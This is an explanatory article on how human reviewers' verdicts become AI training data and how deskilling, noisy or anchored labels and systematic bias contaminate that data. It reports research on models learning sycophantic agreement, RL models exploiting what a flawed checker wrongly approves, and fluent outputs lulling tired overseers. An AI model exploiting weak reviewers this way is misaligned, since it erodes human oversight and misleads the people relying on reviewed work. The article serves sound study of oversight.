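# When declining human review is also the AI's training signal

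## How human review becomes training data

Human review of AI means that a person checks what an AI system produces. For example, a doctor reads a drafted note before signing it, a programmer looks over suggested code, or a paid rater picks the better of two chatbot answers. A reviewer here is anyone who approves, rejects, corrects or ranks an AI system's outputs, whether for a wage, as part of a profession or as a user. Companies and regulators usually present review as a safeguard, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But many developers also keep the reviewers' verdicts and use them to train the next version of the system, so reviewers may be helping to train it without realizing it.

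Reviewers who work alongside a good AI system may lose some of the skill that made their verdicts useful as training data. If they do, the system then trains on worse verdicts.

### Retraining

An AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. In training, a program repeatedly compares the model's output with a desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Retraining does the same with newer examples, usually starting from the model's existing weights. Neither process checks whether an example is correct, so the model moves towards whatever output the developer supplies as the desired one.

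Chatbots and coding assistants first train on huge amounts of text, then go through post-training, which makes them useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. Preference fine-tuning moves it towards answers that people like better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has it attempt problems, such as sums, whose answers a program can check. Human review is therefore only part of the training data, and its share is hard to estimate because outsiders do not know the balance of human and AI-generated preferences used in the latest models.

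### The forms a verdict takes

The simplest review signal is a yes or a no, such as a click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. Lambert counts these buttons among the most common ways to collect feedback on models already in use. A developer can train the model to imitate the approved answers, or use an algorithm designed to learn from individual yes-or-no judgments. Either way, the signal carries little information, and it doesn't record whether the reviewer studied the answer for ten minutes or only glanced at it.

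A correction holds more information, because the reviewer supplies the better version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two obvious ways to use one. The developer can train the model to produce the edited text, or can treat the edited text as preferred over the original. Medicine generates many such edits, since clinicians now routinely revise notes that AI "scribes" draft from recorded consultations. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 of these encounters and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change with no support in what the model had been given. Often the clinician knew something the model did not, such as a new laboratory result. Even a good reviewer's accurate edit can therefore be a bad training example, because a model trained on it learns to write down laboratory results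 it has never seen. When the team fine-tuned models on simulated edits of this kind, the drafts came closer to what clinicians write but also contained more unsupported content. Filtering out the unsupported edits and those that reflected only personal preference kept much of the gain and avoided most of the harm.

Pairwise preferences take a longer route into the model. In Anthropic's early work on its chatbot Claude, a labeller conversed with the model, saw two possible replies and marked which was better on an eight-point scale, which the developers then reduced to a plain choice of one over the other. Developers use such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that scores outputs and whose scores then steer the training of the first. In the standard version, which Lambert derives in full, the reward model gives replies A and B the scores r_A and r_B, and the predicted probability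 that a reviewer prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If replies A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a reviewer chooses A is one half; if A leads by two points, it is about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores to make the reviewers' actual choices as probable as possible. If they chose the worse reply, its score goes up. The reward model then grades many replies that no person reads, so a habit in the reviewers' choices can affect far more than the pairs they saw.

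Professionals' decisions sometimes become training data without anyone intending to give feedback, because a developer later trains on the ordinary records that store them. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes models from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, that were trained on 115 billion medical events from the records of 118 million patients. The models predict the next event, such as a diagnosis, a medication order or a test result. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor trained on the same database, which now covers more than 300 million patients. These models are trained to predict a doctor's diagnosis like any other event, and the diagnosis code is the same whether the doctor reached it independently or accepted a suggestion from another AI system.

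Implicit signals come from what users do as they work. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, proposes the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that the company trained it on which suggestions users accepted and rejected. Releasing a new version and gathering data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2026 the company extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing an improved version as often as every five hours.

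GitHub made a similar policy change for its coding assistant, Copilot. It announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on individual users' data unless they opted out. This data includes the outputs users accept or modify and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Business and enterprise accounts are exempt. Ordinary replies can also serve as a training signal. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that trains a model on users' follow-up messages, without any ratings.

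### Guarding and teaching

Suppose an AI system drafts a discharge summary with the wrong dose of a drug, and the reviewing doctor does not notice. If the review is used only to catch errors, the mistake affects one patient. It may be serious, but it does not make the system worse. If the hospital's supplier also trains the system on signed summaries, the wrong dose becomes part of an example of good work. The next version is then a little more likely to make the same mistake in similar cases, and its drafts go to doctors who have already missed it once.

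A single bad example among millions will rarely change a model noticeably, and developers test new versions before release, as Cursor does with each new Composer. Errors that many reviewers miss in the same way are more dangerous because their effects add up.

Cursor's own arithmetic shows how a reviewer's alertness can decide which way training pushes. In the simplified reward that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If users accept a certain kind of suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

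0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Suppose a kind of suggestion looks fine but is wrong. (The acceptance figures here are invented for illustration, and the company's real reward is more complicated.) If alert programmers accept it one time in ten, the average reward is −0.15, and training teaches the model to stop offering it. If hurried programmers accept it four times in ten, the average reward is +0.15, and training encourages the mistake. Correctness affects the reward only through the user's decision, so the result depends on the reviewers' catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that they reject or correct. In this example the catch rate fell from 90% to 60%, and the effect of training changed sign at 75%.

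*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where a person prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises action, and to machine learning, where a person supplies data. Someone who supervises an AI agent today, a system that carries out many steps on its own, may do all three with one click on "approve".

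### The loop in five steps

The worry about declining review joins these pieces into a cycle:

1. The AI improves, and people hand it more of the work.
2. People practise that work less.
3. They catch fewer of the errors the AI still makes.
4. More of those errors enter the training data as approved examples.
5. The next model repeats them, and its output goes back to the same reviewers.

The early steps are an old concern. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a modern case, in which a lawyer spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them and may lose the ability to notice what a contract has left out. This is called deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine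 now does the work that used to exercise it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a tired overseer approves quickly and accepts explanations as long as they read fluently. If developers treat such approvals as success when they retrain the model, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which weaken scrutiny further. They call this a "potential" feedback loop, which is apt because theirs is a position paper and does not measure the cycle. The loop differs from model collapse, the loss of quality or variety in a model trained repeatedly on earlier models' outputs, which can happen without any reviewer.

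The cycle doesn't necessarily lead to worse models, because a better AI makes fewer errors for a weakened reviewer to miss. The outcome depends on whether the model's errors become rarer faster than reviewers get worse at catching them. Timing also matters. Cursor can release a new model within hours, while people presumably lose skills over months or years, so a model may go through many versions before its reviewers have changed much.

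Most of the evidence covers single links of this loop. Jeong and colleagues tested whether flawed examples produce a flawed model, using simulated edits. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people catch errors, using judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. On the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, groups of three unaided raters reached the right answer 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups who first saw the model's three leading candidate answers. Accuracy over all questions barely differed. One possible reason for the gap is anchoring, in which a suggestion seen first influences later judgement. However, the comparison was observational and measured only the immediate effect of help, so it provides little evidence about whether skill fades over time.

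### Skill loss in the clinic

The best-known evidence for that step comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors who had become used to the software performed without it.

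Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021, as part of a trial in which the date determined whether it was switched on. The researchers used the records to compare only examinations done without AI, 795 from roughly the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the software arrived and 22.4% afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still lower after exposure to AI, by about 31%.

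This result is striking, but the design cannot establish that AI caused it. The study had no comparison group of doctors working without the software over the same months. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, and older patients have many more adenomas. The analysis adjusted for age using only two bands, under 60 and over. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, an increase that Budzyń and colleagues list as a possible confounder. Doctors who handle nearly twice as many patients might well find fewer adenomas for reasons unrelated to the software. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025)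 that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings.

"Deskilling" may be the wrong word, even if AI was the cause. After the software arrived, the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months of partial help seems a short time to forget how to find an adenoma. The researchers guess that people come to over-rely on such systems and grow less motivated and less focused when working alone. That would be a change in attention more than a loss of ability. The distinction may make little difference to the training data, since an inattentive reviewer can miss as much as an unskilled one. It would matter a good deal to anyone trying to fix the problem, because more practice might not cure inattention.

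The study measured how well doctors find adenomas unaided. This is close to their catch rate but not the same, because the study did not test whether doctors noticed when the software had missed something. It also did not examine what would happen if the software then trained on the doctors' findings.

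## What an imperfect reviewer lets into the training set

How many errors reach the training data depends on how often the model is wrong and how often the reviewer notices. Take 1,000 outputs from a model with an error rate e of 10%, so that 100 are wrong, and a reviewer with a catch rate s of 0.8. The reviewer rejects 80 of the wrong outputs and approves the other 20, along with all 900 right ones. If the developer trains on everything approved, 20 of the 920 examples are wrong, or 2.2%. This is the contamination rate c, the share of wrong items among those that passed review and entered the training data. In general, the reviewer rejects a share es of all outputs and approves a share e(1 − s) that is wrong, so

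c = e(1 − s) / (1 − es).

If the catch rate falls to 0.3, the reviewer approves 70 wrong outputs and c rises to 70/970, or 7.2%. The contamination rate of the model's next training set more than triples, even though the model is no worse than before.

When s is 0.3, the model's error rate has to fall by roughly two thirds, to about 3.1%, to bring contamination back to 2.2% and offset the reviewer's loss of skill.

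### Rejecting right answers

The formula assumes that the reviewer never rejects a right output, which is generous. Suppose the reviewer also rejects a share q of the right ones. The calculation is then easier in odds, the ratio of wrong to right examples:

c / (1 − c) = [e / (1 − e)] × [(1 − s) / (1 − q)].

With q at 0.2, the weaker reviewer approves 720 right outputs and 70 wrong ones, and contamination rises from 7.2% to 8.9%. If q equals s, the reviewer rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so contamination is e and review only discards data. If q is larger than s, the approved set is more contaminated than the unreviewed one.

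*Rate or Fate* (2026) derives the same boundary for reinforcement learning. In its mathematical model, wrong answers die out as long as the checker approves right answers more often than wrong ones, and they take over if it approves wrong answers more often.

False rejections seem to do little harm when the reviewer is well above the line. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs on programming tasks with errors deliberately added to an automatic checker's verdicts. When the checker wrongly approved 5% of bad programs and wrongly rejected 5% of good ones, the model's average test score peaked at 0.892. With false rejections at 50%, it peaked at 0.896. With both rates at 50%, which made the verdicts no better than a coin toss, it peaked at 0.781. Each setting used a single random seed, so the small gap between the first two scores is not meaningful. *Checking the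 Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, concludes that false approvals do more harm than false rejections when checkers are equally good at telling right from wrong.

Human reviewers may reject answers less evenly than a program that makes random errors. A reviewer who rejects correct answers because they look unfamiliar selectively removes those answers from the training set, and c does not measure this loss.

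### When errors cancel and when they add up

The contamination rate also doesn't measure whether the errors resemble one another. Random errors, such as a tired reviewer clicking the wrong button, are equally likely on every item. Systematic errors depend on the output's characteristics, so different reviewers make the same mistake on the same sort of item.

Pairwise preferences show the difference most clearly. Suppose that a share p of careful reviewers would prefer reply A to reply B, and that each recorded choice then flips at random with probability f. The recorded share for A consists of the choices for A that survive, (1 − f)p, and the choices for B that flip, f(1 − p). Together these make

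f + (1 − 2f)p.

With p at 90% and f at 20%, the recorded share is 74%, which still favours A. In the standard reward model, a 90% preference corresponds to a score gap of 2.2 points and a 74% preference to a gap of 1.05, so the reward model learns the right order but with about half the gap. More labels help, because the majority of eleven independent labels of this quality favours A about 96% of the time. A developer who knows f can also recover p on average by subtracting f from the recorded share and dividing by 1 − 2f. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives a version of this correction for preference training and puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. If f is 50%, the divisor is zero and nothing can be learned from the labels.

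*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair. Imagine that reviewers make no flips on three quarters of the pairs. On the remaining quarter, the wrong answer is the more fluent one, and choices flip 80% of the time. The average flip rate is still 20%, but on the fluent quarter the right answer's share drops from 90% to 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 26%. The majority of eleven labels then picks the wrong answer about 96% of the time, and collecting more labels makes that error more likely. The textbook correction also makes the estimate worse, because a developer who assumes a flip rate of 0.2 everywhere would correct 26% to 10%.

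Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result for one bias, the tendency to favour replies that agree with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited data and preferences that the reward model can represent exactly. Under those conditions, the learned reward favours agreement on average if and only if the reviewers' choices do, as measured by their average log-odds. They also used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies per prompt. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies got the higher average score. The experiment did not trace those scores back to particular human choices, so it shows that the bias is common but not that reviewers caused it.

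Reviewers do not have to influence each other for this to happen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that averaging does not remove a persistent shift in one direction, even when every rater works independently. Their paper offers a hypothesis about stress among paid raters, not a measurement, but the statistical point would also apply to reviewers who had all lost the same skill.

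Some systematic errors are harmless, though. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that shifting preference ratings systematically left performance on clean test data almost unchanged, while random errors steadily degraded it. This is plausibly because a uniform shift largely preserves the order of the answers, much as a harsh examiner can still rank students correctly. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) develop a theory of repeated retraining that similarly separates noise with the same distribution for every output from noise that depends on the output. Bias is dangerous when it favours some answers over others for reasons unrelated to quality.

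### Noisy preferences in practice

People are inconsistent enough for this arithmetic to matter. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten raters judge the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices the second time. They preferred the same reply 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. If raters had a settled preference for each pair but randomly flipped some choices on both days, these figures would imply flip rates of about 15% and 29%. That is a rough conversion from a tiny sample, and some of the raters may have had no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this is often the case in annotation work.

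Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured what such flips do to a reward model. Wu took 160,800 pairs of chatbot replies from a public Anthropic dataset, randomly swapped the preferred and rejected reply in 0% to 50% of them, and tested the trained models on unaltered pairs. In a model with 86 million parameters, the average score gap between preferred and rejected replies halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved at 33%. (By the flip formula, the gap for a 90% preference halves at 19%.) Yet the usual quality measure, how often the model ranks the preferred reply higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the pairs were swapped. As the formula predicts for random flips, the models became less confident but not confidently wrong.

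Which labels were wrong mattered a great deal. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the widest score gap, the signal stayed largely intact. Swapping the 30% with the narrowest gap almost destroyed it, and the small model then reversed 40% of the preferences it showed when trained on clean data. Random swaps at the same rate reversed about 20%. Reviewers are also most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so the same number of mistakes could do more damage in real data than in a simulation that spreads them evenly.

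Xu and colleagues looked at the chatbot itself. They made flips depend on features of each pair, such as the length of the replies, and trained several models with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Another AI model then compared each trained model's answers with the answers the same model gave before preference training.

| Model | Flipped labels | Clean test pairs ranked correctly | Win rate against the starting model |
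|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 73.9% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 65.0% | 56.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 71.4% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62.1% | 35.4% |

A win rate below 50% means preference training made the model worse. In a smaller model trained on a different dataset, flipping 10% of the labels cut ranking accuracy only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but the win rate fell from 87% to 34%. In one series, the win rate dropped and then recovered as the share of flipped labels rose, which suggests the individual numbers are unreliable. The flips also followed an artificial rule rather than the habits of real reviewers.

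Heavy noise does not always ruin a model either. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model trained in the ordinary way with 40% of its labels flipped still beat its starting version 62% of the time, according to an AI judge. Three human annotators reached nearly the same figure on 100 samples.

The difference between random and systematic errors is greatest in reinforcement learning, where a model can discover what a checker wrongly approves and then produce more of it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), moderate random errors slowed training without much affecting the final result. When the checker wrongly approved answers containing the word "python", the model's true performance fell to nearly zero. When the trigger was "Certainly", training stalled at a mediocre level. *Checking the Checkers* concludes from such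 results that the rate of a checker's errors matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce them, but adds that the evidence is strong only in a narrow set of conditions. The checkers in these experiments were mostly automatic. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) examines label errors in ordinary supervised training. Its models, which learned to outline structures in heart ultrasound images, coped fairly well with random errors in the training outlines and noticeably worse with systematic ones.

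### What fading skill would do to the labels

None of these experiments followed reviewers who were losing skill, so what follows is inference. Inattention should produce mostly random misses, but a loss of knowledge should produce systematic ones, because the reviewer still has to decide and will tend to go by whatever is easy to judge. A doctor who has half forgotten a rare drug interaction can still tell whether a note is well written. Reviewers would probably keep noticing obvious errors, such as a dose a hundred times too high, long after they had stopped noticing subtle ones.

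Reviewers' errors cluster in this way even without deskilling. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 online workers to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and taking the majority raised accuracy to 80.6%. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every sentence, the majority of even five ratings would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that many workers misjudged the same sentences.

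Those sentences also tended to be the ones that machines got wrong. Jain and colleagues took the 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker was least confident and had people rate them without help. The raters were right 71.3% of the time where the AI was right, and 61.5% where it was wrong. This is awkward for a training loop, because a reviewer helps most where the model is wrong.

When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, who had had more practice by then, unaided accuracy was 82.7%. This fits the idea that checking is a skill that depends on use, although it shows only that practice builds the skill, not that disuse erodes it. A bonus for accuracy raised performance on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but did not significantly improve performance overall. Some of the raters' mistakes on those sentences therefore came from a lack of effort,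 which money can partly fix.

There is also evidence that surface features sway reviewers and that models exaggerate the effect. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 examples from the training data of several popular reward models. When only one of two replies used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. In a separate test, with pairs of replies rewritten to differ mainly in one feature, models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time. People often liked the formatting too, so this need not be an error. But across the five features studied, which included jargon and vagueness, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. *WorldPM* (2025) found that reward models rely less on style as they get larger and train on more data. Scaling should therefore remove the models' own exaggeration,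 but not a preference present in the human labels.

An invented example shows how an average can hide the problem. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 cases are routine and 100 are hard, and that the model gets 45 of the routine cases and 55 of the hard ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 10%, as before. If a skilled reviewer catches 80% of the errors in both groups, 2.2% of the approved examples are wrong. If the reviewer's skill then fades only on hard cases, and the catch rate there drops to 20%, overall contamination rises to 5.6%, which might not alarm anyone. But contamination among the approved hard cases rises from 20% to 49%, so the next model would learn those cases from examples that are wrong about half the time.

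*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a similar pattern with automatic tests that were too lenient. The share of wrongly approved programs did not grow during training, as theory predicts when a checker approves correct programs more often than incorrect ones. But nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated on tasks the researchers could identify in advance.

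### Corrections and bare approvals

An approval marks the whole output as good, including any part the reviewer skipped. Asking reviewers for a reason may help less than hoped. Another part of Wu's study asked 50 annotators to choose between two replies and then justify their choice. Four times per annotator, the screen instead showed the reply they had not chosen. Annotators failed to object in 91% of these 200 cases, and many wrote a confident defence of the reply they had rejected.

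Rejecting a bad example keeps it out of the approved set but doesn't replace it with a good one. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) reports that most research on finding mislabelled data also deletes the suspect items, which is practical when the dataset is large and errors are few. Hard cases rarely meet those conditions. In the example above, the skilled reviewer's approvals leave 45 right examples of hard cases and 11 wrong ones.

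If the skilled reviewer corrects the 44 errors they catch in hard cases, all 100 hard cases stay in the data and 89 of them are right. Contamination among hard cases falls from 20% to 11%. Across all 1,000 cases it falls only from 2.2% to 2.0%, because most of the model's outputs needed no correction. A correction also makes a cleaner preference pair. If the draft and the edited version differ only in a drug's dose, the model can learn little else from the comparison, whereas two independently written drafts may also differ in length, tone and formatting.

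These advantages shrink as the reviewer's skill falls. The weaker reviewer catches only 11 of the 55 hard errors, so correcting those outputs instead of rejecting them lowers contamination among hard cases from 49% to 44% if every correction is right. If half the corrections are wrong, contamination is about 49%, no better than with rejection. Even accurate corrections can mislead when they draw on facts the model never had, as Jeong and colleagues found with clinicians' edits.

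## How AI suggestions pull reviewers' labels toward the model

The weaker reviewer in those calculations had lost skill, but a reviewer who has lost none can still produce equally bad training data if they see the model's answer before forming their own. This effect is called anchoring, and the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974.

A suggestion changes the question the reviewer answers. Someone sorting customer complaints from scratch asks which of twenty categories fits best, while someone who first sees a suggested category asks whether it is acceptable and considers the other nineteen only if it isn't. Several categories may be acceptable for an ambiguous complaint, so the reviewer can approve one they would not have chosen on their own.

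Suppose a reviewer working alone would catch a share s of wrong outputs, but accepts a share a of all outputs without working out an answer first. The catch rate is then

(1 − a)s.

If s is 0.8 and a is 0.5, the catch rate is 0.4. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, contamination nearly triples, from 2.2% to about 6%, even though the reviewer's skill hasn't changed.

### An experiment with 410 annotators

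Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strong this pull can be. They ran a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses recorded in advance, on 410 people recruited through Prolific, where researchers pay people for online tasks. In the main part, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic and marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or a wish to avoid the virus. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

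One group worked unaided. The others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, as a list labeled as AI-generated, or as options already highlighted in the form. The researchers repeated the plain-list version with Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston.

Annotators with GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds on each New York excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for unaided annotators, perhaps because they also had to rate the suggestions. They reported more confidence in their answers. About 12% of responses to simple comprehension checks were wrong, with no significant difference between groups, so there was no clear sign that the assisted annotators had stopped paying attention.

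Their labels still moved a long way towards GPT-4's. The table shows what share of GPT-4's suggested themes the annotators also assigned, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

| Annotators in agreement | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Assisted majorities adopted roughly 70–80% of the suggestions that unaided majorities had passed over, assuming they also kept every theme the unaided majorities had chosen. The rate was in the same range for annotators who knew the suggestions came from an AI. Annotators agreed unanimously most often when the suggestions were already highlighted on the form.

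Researchers usually treat agreement between annotators as a sign that labels are reliable. Here agreement rose because everyone had seen the same suggestions, and a majority vote can't remove an influence that all five people share.

The shift also made New Yorkers appear to base vaccine decisions on data more often. Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which people said they did this, while annotators who saw GPT-4's plain list found 19. A model trained on the second set of labels would learn that this motive was almost five times as common.

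The experiment provides strong evidence that the suggestions pulled annotators' labels towards the model's, but it doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The themes were open to interpretation, and unaided annotators often disagreed with each other, so some suggestions may have improved on their choices. The annotators were also not specialists, and specialists might have resisted the suggestions more.

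### Why inflated scores hide errors

Developers use human labels to test models as well as to train them. A common test score is F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's tags that the human labels confirm, with recall, the share of the human tags that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect match scores 1, and if precision and recall differ, F1 lies closer to the lower one.

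The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against unaided annotators' labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers scored it against labels that its own suggestions had influenced. GPT-4's largest gain was on the theme of health education and support from community organisations, where its score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

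An invented example shows how an error can disappear from such a score. Suppose a model tags 40 excerpts with a theme, and unaided reviewers also tag 40, but only 20 excerpts are tagged by both. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the reviewers see the model's tags first and accept 15 of the 20 they would otherwise have left out, the answer key grows to 55 tags, the model matches 35 of them, and its F1 rises to 0.74. If those 15 tags were mistakes, they now count as correct, and a developer who trains on the same labels will teach the model to repeat them.

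Counting rejections is no safer. In the opening calculation, the reviewer rejects 8% of all outputs when working alone and 4% when anchored. Anchoring therefore makes the model appear to have halved its errors while its training data gets worse.

Comparing the model with another model might not reveal the problem either. When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the answer key for Llama, Llama scored 0.62, compared with 0.44 against labels from unaided people. The two models apparently departed from human judgement in some of the same ways.

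### Suggestions retrained on the annotator's own labels

That experiment did not train a model on its labels. An older study did, on a small scale. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) asked 21 students to sort tweets about pandemic measures into four classes: unrelated, neutral comment, support and opposition.

Seven students worked unaided. Another seven saw suggestions from a language model that the researchers had trained on 200 tweets with expert labels. The last seven saw the same model's suggestions in the first round. In the second round, each of these seven had a personal model, which the researchers retrained after every ten tweets using both that student's labels and the experts'.

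The researchers mixed in 60 control tweets to measure accuracy. Unaided students labelled 71% of them correctly, students with fixed suggestions 91%, and students in the retraining group 83%. These results are weaker evidence for suggestions than they appear, because the control tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to build the model. The fixed suggestions were right on 97% of them, compared with 68% on expert-labelled tweets held back from training. The test therefore shows little about how students respond to wrong suggestions. The students with fixed suggestions weren't copying blindly, though, since they would then have labelled 97% correctly.

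Retraining made no clear difference to accuracy. The third group had already scored 84% in the first round, with the fixed suggestions, and scored 82% in the second. The group accepted 68% of suggestions in the first round and 69% in the second. Beck and colleagues conclude that retraining did not generally amplify bias, but that its effects varied between students. The more suggestions a student changed, the further the personal model moved from the original. One student whose model had moved relatively little accepted the most suggestions in the second round. The loop would work this way with a compliant reviewer, because the model would train mostly on its own answers and so change little.

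The study was too short, and its training data too well protected, to show whether such a loop would keep reinforcing itself. Each personal model saw at most 70 of the student's labels, alongside the 200 expert ones. The expert labels were reference data, meaning training examples that people had labeled without influence from the model, and they would have kept the model from drifting far. The researchers also excluded a student in the retraining group who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion, which made sense for their purposes. In a commercial system, this student's labels would have gone into the training data unless someone had checked the timings.

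### Experts who scored first

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had reviewers make their own judgments before seeing the AI's. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos without it. They then saw its scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the system's scores by at least two points. They warned the reviewers that the system could be wrong but did not tell them about the changes.

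The analysis covers 26 of these planted errors. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of them and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. They also missed undeserved criticism more often than undeserved praise.

Suppose a developer trained on every score that such experts did not object to, and the system was wrong 10% of the time. By the odds formula given earlier, 6.5% of the approved scores would still be wrong, so expert review would reduce the error rate only modestly.

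The experts' own scores were much less affected. On the planted errors, they revised only 21% of their 312 ratings, and 17% of those revisions, or about 11 ratings, moved towards the false score. Dong and colleagues observe that experts often recognised a bad output without changing their own rating. Leaving the rating alone was often correct because they had already scored the video independently.

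What the developer stores therefore matters a lot. In the same session, the experts gave unreliable verdicts on the AI's scores but largely independent scores of their own. If they had instead edited the AI's scores, many of the errors they did not object to would probably have stayed in the data.

Seeing the AI's assessment may also have made the experts' scores more accurate. On scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. However, no group rescored the videos without AI, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. The researcher who settled the answer key had also read the AI's comments, so the key was not independent of the AI. The improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against various averages of the experts' blind scores. EduPanel's average error was 0.55 points against the researcher's key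 and 0.85 against the blind consensus. The researcher may sometimes have been right where the experts were wrong, but part of this difference could be the same inflation that raised GPT-4's F1.

### Annotators who consult an AI without saying so

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's suggestion protects the data only if that judgement is their own. Paid annotators can open a chatbot in another window. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts.

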